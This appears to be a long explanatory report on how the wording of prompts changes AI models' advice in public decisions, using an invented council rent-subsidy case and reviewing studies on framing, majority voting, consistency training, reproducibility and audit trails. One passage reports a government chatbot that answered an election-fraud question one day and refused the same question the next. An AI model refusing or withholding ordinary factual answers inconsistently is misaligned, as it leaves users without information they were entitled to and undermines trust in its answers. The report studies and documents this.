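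On average, altering the message changed the advice on managing at home about 7 percentage points more often than rerunning the original did. Typos had roughly the average effect, and colourful language had the largest, at 13 points. Changes towards less care rose by almost 5 points. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes the result as a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions to manage at home, but the paper's figure covers changes in both directions.

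Clinicians in this study read only the original messages, for which they supplied the reference answers. The statement that the changes don't affect clinicians' accuracy comes from the MIT News article, which attributes it to follow-up work then under review.

That work is probably *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025). Its human readers were 36 medical students, and it tested changes of gender and tone but not typos. Three students read each version of a case. No student read two versions of the same case, so the study can't show whether an individual student would have changed their answer.

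The researchers measured stability with mutual information, which captures how well the answers to the original cases predict the answers to the altered ones. The students scored higher than the models on nearly every comparison. But the models hardly ever recommended managing at home, and mutual information is low when almost every answer is the same. A model that answers "no" 98% of the time can score at most 0.14 bits, even if rewording never changes its answers, while someone who splits their answers evenly can score up to 1 bit. So the students' advantage may partly reflect their more varied answers.

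The students also disagreed with one another more than the models did. All three students gave the same answer about 14 percentage points less often than all the models did.

But the students' advice changed much more than the models' when GPT-4 turned a case into a dialogue between doctor and patient, or into a summary of that dialogue. After reading summaries, the students recommended managing at home over 30% more often. The summaries may have left out symptoms, so the students weren't necessarily wrong to change their advice. So a council officer who reads a chatbot's summary instead of the full briefing may reach a different decision, even if the chatbot recommends nothing.

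*Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026) examines a task closer to an official decision. Human experts and models assessed people with neurodevelopmental disorders and decided whether to certify them for disability benefits. Neither the arrangement of the information nor the type of photograph significantly affected either group's decisions. Both groups were still inconsistent, because their ratings of how well a person functioned were unrelated to whether they granted the certification.

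A steady answer can also mean that the reader has missed a real difference. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) made tiny edits that changed the meaning of moral scenarios. People's average rating of cutting off an elder's beard rose from −2.94 when the purpose was "to shame him" to 0.48 when it was "to shave him". GPT-4o-mini's rating hardly changed, from −3.90 to −3.82.

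### Is it enough to do better than officials?

Defenders of AI advice can argue that a model only needs to be more consistent than the officials who would otherwise decide alone, since rejecting it for its flaws would leave the existing system's flaws in place. If an asylum seeker's chances can range from 5% to 88% depending on the judge, advice that occasionally reverses when the wording changes might still make outcomes more equal.

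This is a good argument against demanding perfection, but the figures above can't show whether officials decide more consistently with a model than without one. They come from different tasks, and an official who consults a model still adds their own inconsistency. In the invented case, the council could give the same past decisions to two groups of officers, one with the chatbot and one without, and compare how often officers within each group disagree. Greater agreement in the chatbot group could still mean that the chatbot had led everyone to the same mistake.

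In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) argue that an arbitrary decision is not usually a moral wrong in itself. It becomes one when many institutions rely on the same system, because that system can then shut a person out of a wide range of opportunities without good reason.

Suppose a household applies to five councils for help with its rent, and each council's officer has an independent 20% chance of wrongly refusing. All five refuse about once in 3,000 cases. If the councils instead rely on one model that always wrongly refuses the same 20% of households because of how they describe their situation, all five refuse in one case in five. Each council's error rate is 20% either way, but with the shared model a household can't escape the error by applying elsewhere. Real officials share training and guidance, so their errors aren't fully independent either.

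If officers phrase their questions differently, the same household might get different advice from different offices, which would partly break up this pattern. That is a form of randomness, which Creel and Hellman see as a possible remedy for systematic exclusion. But it wouldn't help if the model were responding to the household's own words, which go to every office.

A council that standardises its prompt is still making an arbitrary choice. *From Model Multiplicity to Prompt Multiplicity* (Ganesh, 2025) uses the term prompt multiplicity for cases where prompts with similar overall accuracy lead to different decisions about individuals. For example, two templates might each get 10 of 100 households' applications wrong, with no household in both groups. The choice of template would then decide the outcome for 20 households, and the council could not choose between the templates on accuracy.

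People can also learn which wording gets the decision they want. Ganesh warns that anyone with access to a model can try huge numbers of prompts, and cites research in which exploiting prompt multiplicity doubled the risk of extracting a model's training data. That research concerns attacks on models rather than applications for benefits, but a landlords' association could similarly test a hundred versions of a submission on a public chatbot and send the council the most persuasive one. Applicants also learn to write for human officials, but they can't privately test drafts on the official who will decide their case.

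A committee can also ask an official why they want to end the scheme, point out a fact they missed and expect them to remember it next time. The value of asking is limited, because people often don't know what influenced them, as the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977. Probably few participants in the disease problem would have cited the word "saved" as their reason. Still, the official can commit to a principle and apply it to later cases, whereas a chatbot normally keeps nothing from one session to the next.

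### Asking the same question a thousand times

One clear advantage of a model over an official is that an auditor can ask it the same question a thousand times. An official would remember the question, get tired and realise it was a test. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports such a test with the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. Of 1,000 requests to GPT-4o, 41.5% produced advice to pull the lever and 30.7% produced advice against it. Two people who each asked once would therefore have received opposite advice about a quarter of the time. With OpenAI's o1-mini, 99.2% of the answers were "yes".

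The auditor also has to vary the wording, and even then the test can reveal only the weaknesses it was designed to find. GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost unbiased when Huang swapped "approve" and "oppose" in yes/no questions. Huang's test with neutral labels showed a strong tendency to affirm whatever the model was asked, with a score of 0.42 out of a maximum of 1. A council that had run only the simpler test would have passed the model.

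## Can recommendations be made less dependent on wording?

Recommendations can be made much less dependent on wording, most reliably by standardising the text before the model reads it. Telling a model to ignore the wording works less well, and training has brought only partial gains, mostly in small models. Most of these methods also make the remaining mistakes more uniform.

### One standard wording

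Canonicalization means turning differently worded inputs into one standard form before the model sees them. Zhang and colleagues tried it on gain and loss framing, using the 32 scenarios they had rewritten in conversational language. Whether the original prompt gave a 60% chance of success or a 40% chance of failure, the standard version stated both numbers in the same sentence. In a separate test, they kept the framing and added an instruction to identify both probabilities and ignore whether the outcome was phrased positively or negatively.

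| Prompt | Recommendation changed between gain and loss | Reversed between yes and no | Extra risk rating under loss framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational wording | 34.2% | 0.52% | 0.36 points |
| With the instruction | 22.8% | 1.56% | 0.15 points |
| Both probabilities stated | 6.7% | 0.35% | −0.01 points |

Two runs of the same conversational prompt disagreed 7.1% of the time, so canonicalization removed nearly all of the framing effect. This result was almost guaranteed, because once both framings become the same sentence, the prompts are identical and only repeat-run variation remains.

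Even with the instruction, the two prompts still differed. The model had to convert one description into the other and then ignore the original, but every word of the original still affected the scores of its possible answers.

Instructions did even worse when Hwang and colleagues tested three small models. Telling the models to evaluate objectively raised the share of decisions that changed with framing from 28.6% to 50.7% in Llama 3.1 8B, from 21.9% to 52.3% in Mistral 7B and from 32.3% to 53.1% in Qwen2.5 7B. Asking for reasons before the decision also raised the share. But random answers to a two-option question would change 50% of the time, so the added text may have disrupted the task itself.

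The team had more success when it changed the models' hidden states. Its method, VALIGN, first adds a vector that represents the values a model reports using in decisions. It then removes the part of the resulting state $h^*$ that responds most to urgent or vivid wording:

$$h'=h^*-\sum_i (h^*\cdot v_i)\,v_i,$$

where the $v_i$ are the directions in which such wording typically moves the state. Together with an instruction to rely on core values, this lowered the flip rate to 13.2% in Llama, 18.2% in Mistral and 21.1% in Qwen.

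The method needs access to the model's weights, so it can't be used on most commercial chatbots. It may also remove too much, because a direction that responds to urgent wording could also respond to real urgency. Llama's 13.2% is below the roughly 20% that plain paraphrases caused without the method, which could mean the model became less responsive to its input in general.

### Intake forms

A fixed intake form is the administrative version of canonicalization. In the invented rent case, officers would fill in a form instead of typing a question. They would enter the scheme's cost, the number of households that kept their homes, the number that lost them and the other possible uses of the money. Software would put these entries into a fixed prompt, so wording such as "extend for another year" or "keep going for a further twelve months" would never reach the model.

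Real briefings are harder to standardise than the benchmark, where the researchers knew every probability in advance. An officer who has only the number of households that kept their homes can't enter the number that lost them. If a model converts free text into the standard form instead, the officer's wording may affect the conversion.

Automatic rewriting may still help a chatbot that searches for documents, because a small change in the query can change which documents it finds and therefore what it recommends. Jack and colleagues cite work by Ma and colleagues in which a trained rewriting step before the search recovered some of the lost stability.

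Whoever designs the form decides what it leaves out. A housing department might include a field for evictions prevented but none for the new homes that £1.8 million could build. If officers wrote their own questions, some would probably mention the new homes, but with the form they would all get consistent advice that ignored those homes. The fixed wording also matters, because Zhang and colleagues' standard sentence puts the good outcome first, and reversing the order might change the advice in every case.

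A box for other information would let officers add missing facts, but it would also expose the model to the officers' wording. One compromise is to show the contents of the box to the official who decides but not to the model. The council could also invite tenants and landlords to comment on a draft of the form, and add a field for any fact that officers keep entering in the box.

### Voting over several wordings

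A council that prefers free-form questions can put each question to the model in several wordings and take the majority recommendation. Suppose every wording in the rent case yields "extend" with probability 0.7, and the answers are independent. The probability that at least five of nine answers are "extend" is

$$\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}\,0.7^k\,0.3^{9-k}\approx 0.90.$$

Two officers who each ask once will disagree 42% of the time. If each takes a majority of nine, they will disagree only about 18% of the time. The benefit depends on how close the case is:

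| Rate of "extend" for each wording | Two single answers disagree | Majority of nine is "extend" | Two majorities disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 48% | 73% | 39% |
| 0.7 | 42% | 90% | 18% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 99.9% | 0.2% |

Voting therefore helps least in the closest cases, where wording matters most.

The nine answers are unlikely to be independent. If a program generates the paraphrases from the officer's own question, they may all keep its slant. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a standard formula for how many independent votes $k$ correlated votes are worth:

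$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi},$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between the voters' errors. Kohli had nine models from seven companies judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth only about 2.2 independent ones. The majority was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single model on 71.8%. Nine paraphrases put to a single model might be even more strongly correlated.

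*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives an approximation for the majority's behaviour:

$$P(\text{majority is "extend"})\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{p-\tfrac12}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n_{\text{eff}}}}\right),$$

where $p$ is the rate for each wording and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $p=0.7$ and 2.2 effective votes, the majority is "extend" 74% of the time instead of 90%. If each officer's paraphrases share a slant but the two officers' slants are unrelated, their majorities will disagree 38% of the time, barely less than the 42% for single answers.

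Adding more paraphrases hardly helps. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows that if the average correlation between votes is $\rho$, the variance of the vote share never falls below $p(1-p)\rho$, no matter how many votes there are. With a correlation of 0.39, a thousand paraphrases would raise the 74% to only 76%.

Majority voting can make recommendations more dependent on wording when the paraphrases share a bias. Suppose one officer's question contains a leading phrase that raises the rate of "extend" from 0.4 to 0.7, and all nine paraphrases keep it. A colleague asks the same question neutrally. If each asks once, they get different recommendations 54% of the time. If each takes the majority of nine answers, the first officer gets "extend" 90% of the time and the colleague 27% of the time, so their recommendations differ 69%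 of the time. Voting reduces random variation but doesn't remove the effect of the leading phrase, so the phrase has more influence over the result. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites a proof by Estornell and Liu that majority voting can systematically lock in wrong answers when models' errors are highly correlated.

The council can avoid this by using one fixed set of wordings for all officers, written by people who disagree about the scheme. Half the wordings might ask about extending the scheme and half about ending it. The officers' phrasing would then have no effect on the recommendation, but the choice of wordings in the set would still matter, as it does with a form.

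Experiments support voting mainly for questions with correct answers. *Mind Your Format* (2024) reports that combining five prompt templates raised accuracy in every model it covers and usually reduced the variation between templates. However, taking the most common label worked poorly when there were many categories. In *Finding the Cracks* (2026), giving more weight to answers that stayed the same under paraphrasing beat plain majority voting by 0.8 to 2.4 percentage points on reasoning benchmarks.

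### Sending split votes to a person

A vote of 5 to 4 and a vote of 9 to 0 produce the same majority, but they don't justify the same confidence. According to *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), if each independent vote is right with probability $p$, a majority that leads by $d$ votes is right with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^d}.$$

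With $p=0.7$, the majority of 14 votes is right 94% of the time overall, but only about 84% of the time after an 8–6 split. The rent question has no correct answer, so "right" can only mean the recommendation the model gives more often. By this formula, the majority matches that recommendation 70% of the time after a 5–4 vote, which is no better than a single answer, and almost 99% of the time after a 7–2 vote.

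The council could therefore refer a case to a person unless at least eight of nine wordings produce the same answer. If the answers are independent, it would refer 80% of cases when each wording yields "extend" at a rate of 0.7, and 7% when the rate is 0.95. This requires nine requests for every question, plus staff time for the referred cases.

An official already reads the recommendation in an AI-assisted decision, so sending the case to another person helps only if it adds something to that review. A second officer could reach a view from the briefing without seeing the model's answer. Alternatively, the committee could receive the best answer on each side and the vote, which the council would also need to record.

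Some errors will get through even when every vote agrees. Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and matched the majority of 100 human annotators on 90.9% of those. Independent models of the same accuracy would have matched it 99.99% of the time when unanimous. Checking only the cases where votes differ would miss the 9% of unanimous answers that differed from the human majority, so the council should also have someone check a random sample of unanimous cases.

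### Training for consistency

Developers can also train a model to answer consistently. In Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, the training needs no correct answers. The model answers each question under 4 to 15 prompt templates. If more than half of the answers agree, the training treats that answer, $c^*$, as the correct one and minimises

$$-\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\log p\big(c^*\mid x^{(v)}\big),$$

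where $x^{(v)}$ is the question in template $v$ and $V$ is the number of templates. This makes the majority answer more likely under every template. A second term pulls the outputs for dissenting or less confident templates towards those for the most confident templates in the majority. If there is no majority, the training skips the question.

Across 11 datasets, Qwen2.5 3B gave the same answer under two prompt templates 66.9% of the time before training and 78.5% afterwards. F1, a measure of accuracy, rose by 8.9 points. Training on the majority answer alone achieved nearly the same result. On datasets the model hadn't trained on, agreement rose in 64 of 80 combinations. But the tests covered only two small models, on tasks with fixed labels, so the gains may not carry over to a page of policy advice from a large model.

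Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, worked with free-form advice. In group-relative policy optimization, the model writes several answers to a group of related prompts, and each answer receives a reward $R$. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage over the group:

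$$\hat A=\frac{R-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

The reward favours answers that contain a lot of information, in similar amounts across the group. It measures information by entropy, which depends only on how often each symbol occurs in the text. "The council should extend the scheme, not end it" and "The council should end the scheme, not extend it" contain the same symbols equally often, so the reward would score these opposite recommendations as perfectly consistent.

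The evidence that the training worked is also weak. The team used Llama 3.2 1B and compared its answers to job and investment questions from men and women. This tests the effect of adding a detail about the person, not the effect of paraphrasing. After training, the entropy gap fell from 0.06 to zero for jobs and from 0.21 to 0.03 for investments. Neither gap was statistically significant before training (p = 0.07 and 0.16), so the experiment doesn't show there was an inconsistency to remove.

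In a broader comparison, *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026) found that specialised training objectives often added little. The study trained four models of up to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with new kinds of task. One method penalised differences between the outputs for equivalent prompts, and another drew the hidden states for those prompts closer together. Both methods partly achieved these aims in training, but the benefit largely disappeared on the new tasks.

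Simply training on varied templates, with one template per batch, usually did as well or better. In Llama 3.2 1B, it raised the worst template's score from 0.21 to 0.36 out of 1. Putting all the templates for an example in the same batch narrowed the range of scores further, but mainly by lowering the best score. Across the methods, the gap between the best and worst templates remained as high as 40% to 57% of performance.

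The comparison didn't include Flip-Flop Consistency, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other. A council normally can't retrain a supplier's model, but it can ask for test results on wordings and tasks that the supplier left out of training.

### Does longer reasoning help?

Longer reasoning seems to help most when the model can calculate the answer. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) found that gain and loss framing and the order of the options had little effect on reasoning models when they chose between bets with stated payoffs and probabilities. Comparisons between related open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was a key difference between reasoning models and conversational ones.

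This steadiness may not extend to advice. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the reasoning models in that study, but in Zhang and colleagues' main test its recommendations changed with framing in 32.6% of cases. Those prompts gave a probability but not all the payoffs, so the model couldn't calculate which choice was better.

There is little evidence that reasoning makes models more consistent across plain paraphrases. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) compared five models with reasoning switched on and with it switched off or kept to a minimum. In both modes, every model gave the same verdict on both wordings of a moral scenario in at least nine of ten pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored ten without reasoning and nine with it. With so few pairs and such high scores, the test had little chance of detecting an improvement. The average amount of reasoning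 also varied widely, from 33 tokens for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5.

Jack and colleagues found that reasoning effort had a small effect for reworded product questions, but this result comes from GPT-5.4 mini alone. Elkins and Chun's syntactic framing audit had mixed results. In *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), emotional storytelling had no significant effect on the decisions of two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. The intervals extend about 10 percentage points either side of the estimates, so a moderate effect is still possible.

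In the rent case, the council could ask a reasoning model to calculate the cost of extending the scheme and the cost of ending it, using figures from the briefing. The officers could then weigh those costs against the effect on the households.

### When more agreement is worse

Zhang and colleagues point out that stable advice can still be inappropriate. If "extend" is bad advice and each wording produces it 70% of the time, a majority vote over nine independent answers will be wrong 90% of the time.

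Some results for Flip-Flop Consistency follow this pattern. On a dataset that tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, training raised agreement between templates in Llama 3.2 3B from 59.5% to 65.1%, but F1 fell from 35.4 to 29.8. Hejabi and colleagues found that their Qwen model's majority answers were least reliable on this dataset, so training on those answers could easily reinforce mistakes.

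Forced agreement can also hide how close a case is. If eight of 15 templates produce "extend" and seven produce "end", the training pushes all 15 towards "extend". An auditor who later rewords the question may get the same answer every time and conclude that the case was clear. Hejabi and colleagues didn't test whether the trained model's confidence still matched its accuracy. A fixed form at a temperature of 0 can also hide a close case, so the council should also run the form several times at a temperature of 1.

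Sometimes the original wording contains information that the standard version loses. For example, a form could reduce a household's "we have to be out by Friday" to "at risk of eviction: yes". Prabhune and colleagues accept that advice should vary with relevant circumstances, as medical advice does for a pregnant patient, but argue that loan eligibility and explanations of policy shouldn't depend on phrasing. By that standard, the form needs a field for the household's deadline but not for the tone of its message.

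Before adopting any of these remedies, the council should check that the model still responds to changes that matter, such as a tenfold cost or a missing briefing. If a remedy weakens those responses, some of the added consistency comes from ignoring the evidence.

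## What must an audit trail record?

An audit trail for AI advice should let someone else trace what happened, replay the exchange, and see whether equivalent wordings would have produced the same advice. Most proposed logs support tracing well. Replay often becomes impossible within a year or two, and a log can't show the effect of rewording unless somebody tested it.

### Three checks

Tracing shows what the officer asked, what the model answered and who approved the result. Replaying the prompt shows whether the model still gives the same answer, and testing reworded versions shows whether equivalent prompts get that answer too.

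| What the council keeps | Tracing | Replay | Rewording test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes of the prompt and answer | Only if someone kept the texts | No | No |
| The officer's question and the answer | In part | No | No |
| The full prompt, sources, system version, settings, answer and approval | Yes | While the system exists | Only if the auditor runs a new test while the system exists |
| All of the above, plus every attempt and the results of a rewording test | Yes | While the system exists | Yes |

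A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and almost any change to the text produces a different code. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* stores only hashes by default, to keep as little data as possible. An auditor can use a hash to confirm that a prompt the officer supplies later is the one the model received, but not to recover a prompt that nobody kept.

Even a perfect log of one exchange can't show the effect of rewording, because it contains only one wording. An auditor can use the logged briefing and system prompt to test other wordings, but only if the system is still running. The council should therefore run the rewording test around the time of the decision and keep the results.

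Tracing also depends on how the council organises its files. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) describes a test in which a model acting as auditor looked for specific pieces of evidence in 44 records from a system that develops trading strategies. It found all of the evidence when the files were ordered by stage and linked to each other, 43.2% when the same files had no such order, and 27.6% when only the final files were available. It could replay all 44 decisions from the organised records and none from the others. The auditor had the same limited number of lookups each time, so it might have found more in the disorganised files with a higher limit.

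### Serving the stored answer or asking again

Some software offers replay without running the model again. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that repeats the program's steps and takes the model's answer from the log whenever a request's hash matches a recorded one. In strict mode, it stops at the first step that differs from the record. Because the model's answers come from the log, a run that passes shows only that the software around the model behaves as before, though the paper treats it as proof of reproducibility.

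*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a recorder for AI agents, one of whose replay modes also serves stored answers. The report calls running a hosted model again "a new experiment, not a reproduction". Replaying the log could help the council's auditor check whether the software put the original answer in the right category, but the auditor has to ask the model again to find out whether the advice was stable.

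### Why the same prompt can get a different answer

Even at temperature 0, the answer can vary because the server processes the officer's request in a batch with other people's requests, which the officer can't control. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be fully repeatable for a given batch, but the order of addition depends on the batch's size and shape. Vasilyev cites work by Atıl and colleagues in which accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs at temperature 0.

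Engineers can now prevent this. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, published routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the routines gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B but reduced the server's throughput by about 61.5%. Two common programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, have adopted the approach.

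Later methods try to limit the slowdown to requests that need repeatable output. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that under the original approach, a single such request can slow the whole batch and cut throughput by 56%. Its method generates text at normal speed, checks it against a repeatable calculation and rolls the text back if the two differ. *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the batch size and the shape of the calculation, so that protected requests give identical output with standard software. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) lists six schemes of this kind for language models.

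Whoever runs the server has to install these fixes, so a council that buys access to a chatbot has to ask its supplier for them. They make output repeatable only when the prompt is identical, so they don't reduce the effect of wording. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues for keeping models' variability instead of making them deterministic. An auditor can use repeatable output for replay and ordinary runs to see how much the advice varies.

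Settings can be another obstacle. A seed is a number that fixes the random draws, but the model supplier Cohere warns in its documentation that model updates may invalidate a seed. In the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, users report that they can't change the temperature from its default of 1. The record should therefore note which settings the council chose and which the supplier fixed.

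#### Versions that change or expire

*Stochastic CHAOS* also points out that a supplier may put a new version behind an existing model name. A council can reduce this risk by pinning, which means requesting a specific dated version, but suppliers eventually retire those versions. According to OpenAI's list of retirements, the GPT-5 version dated 7 August 2025 will shut down on 11 December 2026, 16 months later. The company promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster change, but the same list shows only three months' notice for GPT-4.1.

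Suppose the council in the invented case used that version of GPT-5 in March 2026 to help decide on a one-year extension. By January 2027, the extension would still be running, but an auditor could no longer replay the exchange through the standard service. OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown. A council can avoid the problem by keeping its own copy of an open model, along with the software and suitable hardware to run it.

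The council also needs its own copies of its prompts. OpenAI scheduled its service for storing reusable prompts to shut down on 30 November 2026. After that, an auditor could not find a stored prompt's text from a log that contained only the prompt's identifier.

#### Hidden text and search results

Besides the system prompt, the hidden part of a prompt may include facts about the user that some chatbots save from earlier conversations. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, tested the effect of one remembered sentence on six recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models answered five questions about the 2026 American midterm elections, with the same ten search results for each question. When the memory named a publisher the user liked to read, that publisher appeared among the first three cited sources 33 to 39 percentage points more often. A memory about the user's houseplant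 had no detectable effect.

Hagar measured which sources the models cited, not what they recommended. But a chatbot that remembers an officer's preference for reports by tenants' groups could give the committee different evidence on the rent scheme.

Hagar's software, TRACE, saves everything it sends to the model at each step. It also saves the model name the researcher requested and the one the supplier reported, since the two may differ. The council can keep a similar record only if its supplier discloses the system prompt and any memories. If the supplier refuses, the council should record that this text is missing and ask the supplier to preserve it.

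A chatbot that searches the web may also change its answer because it finds different pages the next day. The council should save the text of the pages the model read, because someone may edit a page without changing its address. An auditor can then give the model the saved pages, as Hagar did, and tell a change in the search results from a change in the model.

### Changes in the service

Users may notice little when a chatbot service changes. Vasilyev's daily test of chatbots on American policies, which began on 13 September 2026, detected three changes that affected the models' judgments even though the prompts stayed the same.

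| Service | When | What changed in the answers | What a user could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18–21 and 23–24 September | Comments were 16% longer, and the model rated reforms as less effective and less contested | Nothing, unless they asked for its knowledge cutoff, which it gave as August instead of January 2026 |
| Mistral's chatbot | From 27 September | Comments were about three to four times as long, and confidence in judgments of presidential actions fell from 4.1 to 2.9 out of 5 | A renamed option, and a missing one the next day |
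| Claude Opus 5 | Five days between 15 and 21 September | Scores of zero for presidential actions rose from at most 2.5% to 8% or 14%, depending on the effort setting | Nothing |

Mistral partly announced its change. Its release notes described a gradual move to a new interface, but its documentation didn't state which model was behind the new "Think" option. The cause of the change in Opus 5 is unknown. The change ended on the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and the published system prompt for Opus 5 shows no revision during the study.

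Vasilyev chose the five unusual days for Opus 5 after seeing the data, which could exaggerate the contrast. But 11 of 12 measures still differed significantly when all the days before the release of Opus 5.5 were compared with all the days from then on. There is little doubt about Mistral's change, given its size and timing. On five of eight measures, every day after the switch fell outside the range of the days before it.

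Chat interfaces give users no record of the model version, system prompt or tools behind an answer. An officer who asked Opus 5 about the rent scheme on 16 September and again on 23 September could have received a more cautious answer the first time, with nothing in either transcript to explain why. Vasilyev detected the changes by asking the same questions every day. A council could do the same with a few fixed test questions and keep the results with its decision records.

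A government chatbot provided a more public example two weeks into Vasilyev's study. The American government launched America.gov on 29 September 2026 to help people find official information and services. When asked that day whether there had been widespread fraud in the 2020 election, the chatbot replied that official assessments had not found fraud on a scale that changed the outcome. On 30 September it refused to answer the same question and said that it did not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump*.

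*Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the chatbot refused to answer some Axios journalists on the same day that it answered a colleague in Arkansas. Another colleague, in Florida, got different responses to "Who won the 2020 election?" and to a question about what federal sources say about who won. By the time the article appeared, the chatbot was again giving Lotz answers like those from launch day.

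Experts who spoke to Lotz suggested several explanations. Someone may have changed the hidden instructions. The service uses both Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, which may respond to such questions differently. The questions may also have been so close to the model's threshold for "too political" that the outcome was random. The two wordings in Florida can't show which explanation is right, because the journalists didn't report repeat runs of each.

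A log of the system prompt, the model that answered and the time would rule out some of these explanations. It should also show whether the answer came from a cache, a store of earlier answers. America.gov says it may reuse some answers for up to two hours. An auditor who repeats a question within that time may receive the stored copy and conclude that the model is stable.

### Discarded attempts

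Someone who keeps only the answer they wanted can produce a genuine but misleading record. Suppose each wording of the rent question has a 20% chance of producing "extend", and the answers are independent. The chance that at least one of ten wordings does so is

$$1-0.8^{10}\approx 0.89.$$

Even three attempts would produce at least one "extend" almost half the time. An officer who stops at the first "extend" needs five attempts on average. If the officer files only the last attempt, the committee sees a recommendation to extend the scheme, although the model usually recommends ending it.

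This can happen without anyone intending to mislead. Ten officers might each ask once, and only the one who likes the answer might pass it on.

In the audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues propose, the hash of each entry depends on the entry before it, so a later alteration breaks the chain. But an attempt that was never logged leaves the chain intact, so checking the hashes won't detect it. The council's system therefore has to log every request automatically and link it to the case, so the officer can't choose what to record. The council also has to require staff to disclose outside attempts, because an officer could still experiment on a personal phone.

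An audit trail should also record the order of events. *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* (Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman) cites a study of a court in Shenzhen, China, where judges decided on an outcome and then asked a model to justify it. A log of such a session might look as if the judge had followed the model's advice. If officers write down their provisional view before they ask, an auditor can tell whether the model might have influenced the decision.

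### Judge Newsom's published queries

Kevin Newsom, an American federal appeals judge, disclosed more about his use of chatbots than most officials do. *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024) concerned whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Newsom asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard, and reported that both answers suggested it might. The answers didn't decide the case, but he published his questions and the chatbots' replies in an appendix.

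Nielsen and colleagues found that the appendix contained too little information to check the result. It didn't date the queries. Google had replaced Bard with Gemini three months before the court published the decision, so nobody could repeat the Bard query on the same service.

In March 2025, the researchers asked two later models the trampoline question ten times each. Eight of GPT-4's replies were "yes" and the other two leaned towards "yes". All ten of Gemini 1.5's replies leaned towards "no". Newsom had described Bard's reply as more equivocal than ChatGPT's, but there was only one reply from Bard, so we can't know whether it was typical.

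In *United States v. Deleon*, later in 2024, Newsom asked three models ten times each what "physically restrained" means and concluded that the answers shared a common core. This is a good way to measure how much answers vary when the same question is repeated, but, as Nielsen and colleagues point out, he didn't vary the wording. The replication results they report for the trampoline question also use a single wording, so they are evidence that models differ but don't test whether rewording changes the answers.

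Nielsen and colleagues recommend ChainForge, an open-source tool that sends several wordings to several models at once and saves the questions and answers in a file with the date and time. They have an interest in the tool because they maintain a research version, but the features they describe are simple, and a council could build or buy equivalents. They could criticize Newsom only because he had published his questions, so a judge who disclosed nothing would have avoided the criticism.

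### A model record for the rent subsidy case

The table sets out a full record for the invented case. The council, the officer and all the numbers are invented.

| Entry | What the record contains |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to extend the rent subsidy scheme for a year, at £1.8 million for 600 households. The housing committee decides. |
| Officer's view before asking | "Leaning towards extension", written at 9:40 on 12 January |
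| Prompt | The complete text of the officer's question and version 3 of the briefing paper |
| Hidden text | Version 7 of the system prompt, which tells the model to favour prudent budgeting. Memory was off. |
| System | The model name requested, the name the supplier reported, and the date and time |
| Settings | Temperature 1, fixed by the supplier. Medium reasoning effort. No seed. |
| Sources | Saved text of two pages from the council's intranet. Web search was off. |
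| All attempts | 1. "Should the council extend...", without the briefing: "uncertain". 2. "Is it advisable...", with the briefing: "end". 3. "Should the council extend...", with the briefing: "extend". |
| Reasons for new attempts | After 1, the officer noticed the missing briefing. After 2, the officer thought the answer overlooked evictions. |
| Rewording test | Five checked wordings, 100 runs each. The model recommended "extend" in 90, 80, 90, 40 and 70 runs. |
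| Baseline and effect | Repeat runs of the same wording disagreed 31.9% of the time and runs of different wordings 40.2%. The excess is 8.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 12. |
| Test with changed facts | With the cost raised to £18 million, the model recommended "end" in 97 of 100 runs. |
| Human changes | The draft stated that evictions "will" cost more than the scheme. The officer changed this to "may", because the briefing gives a range of £1.5 million to £2.3 million. |
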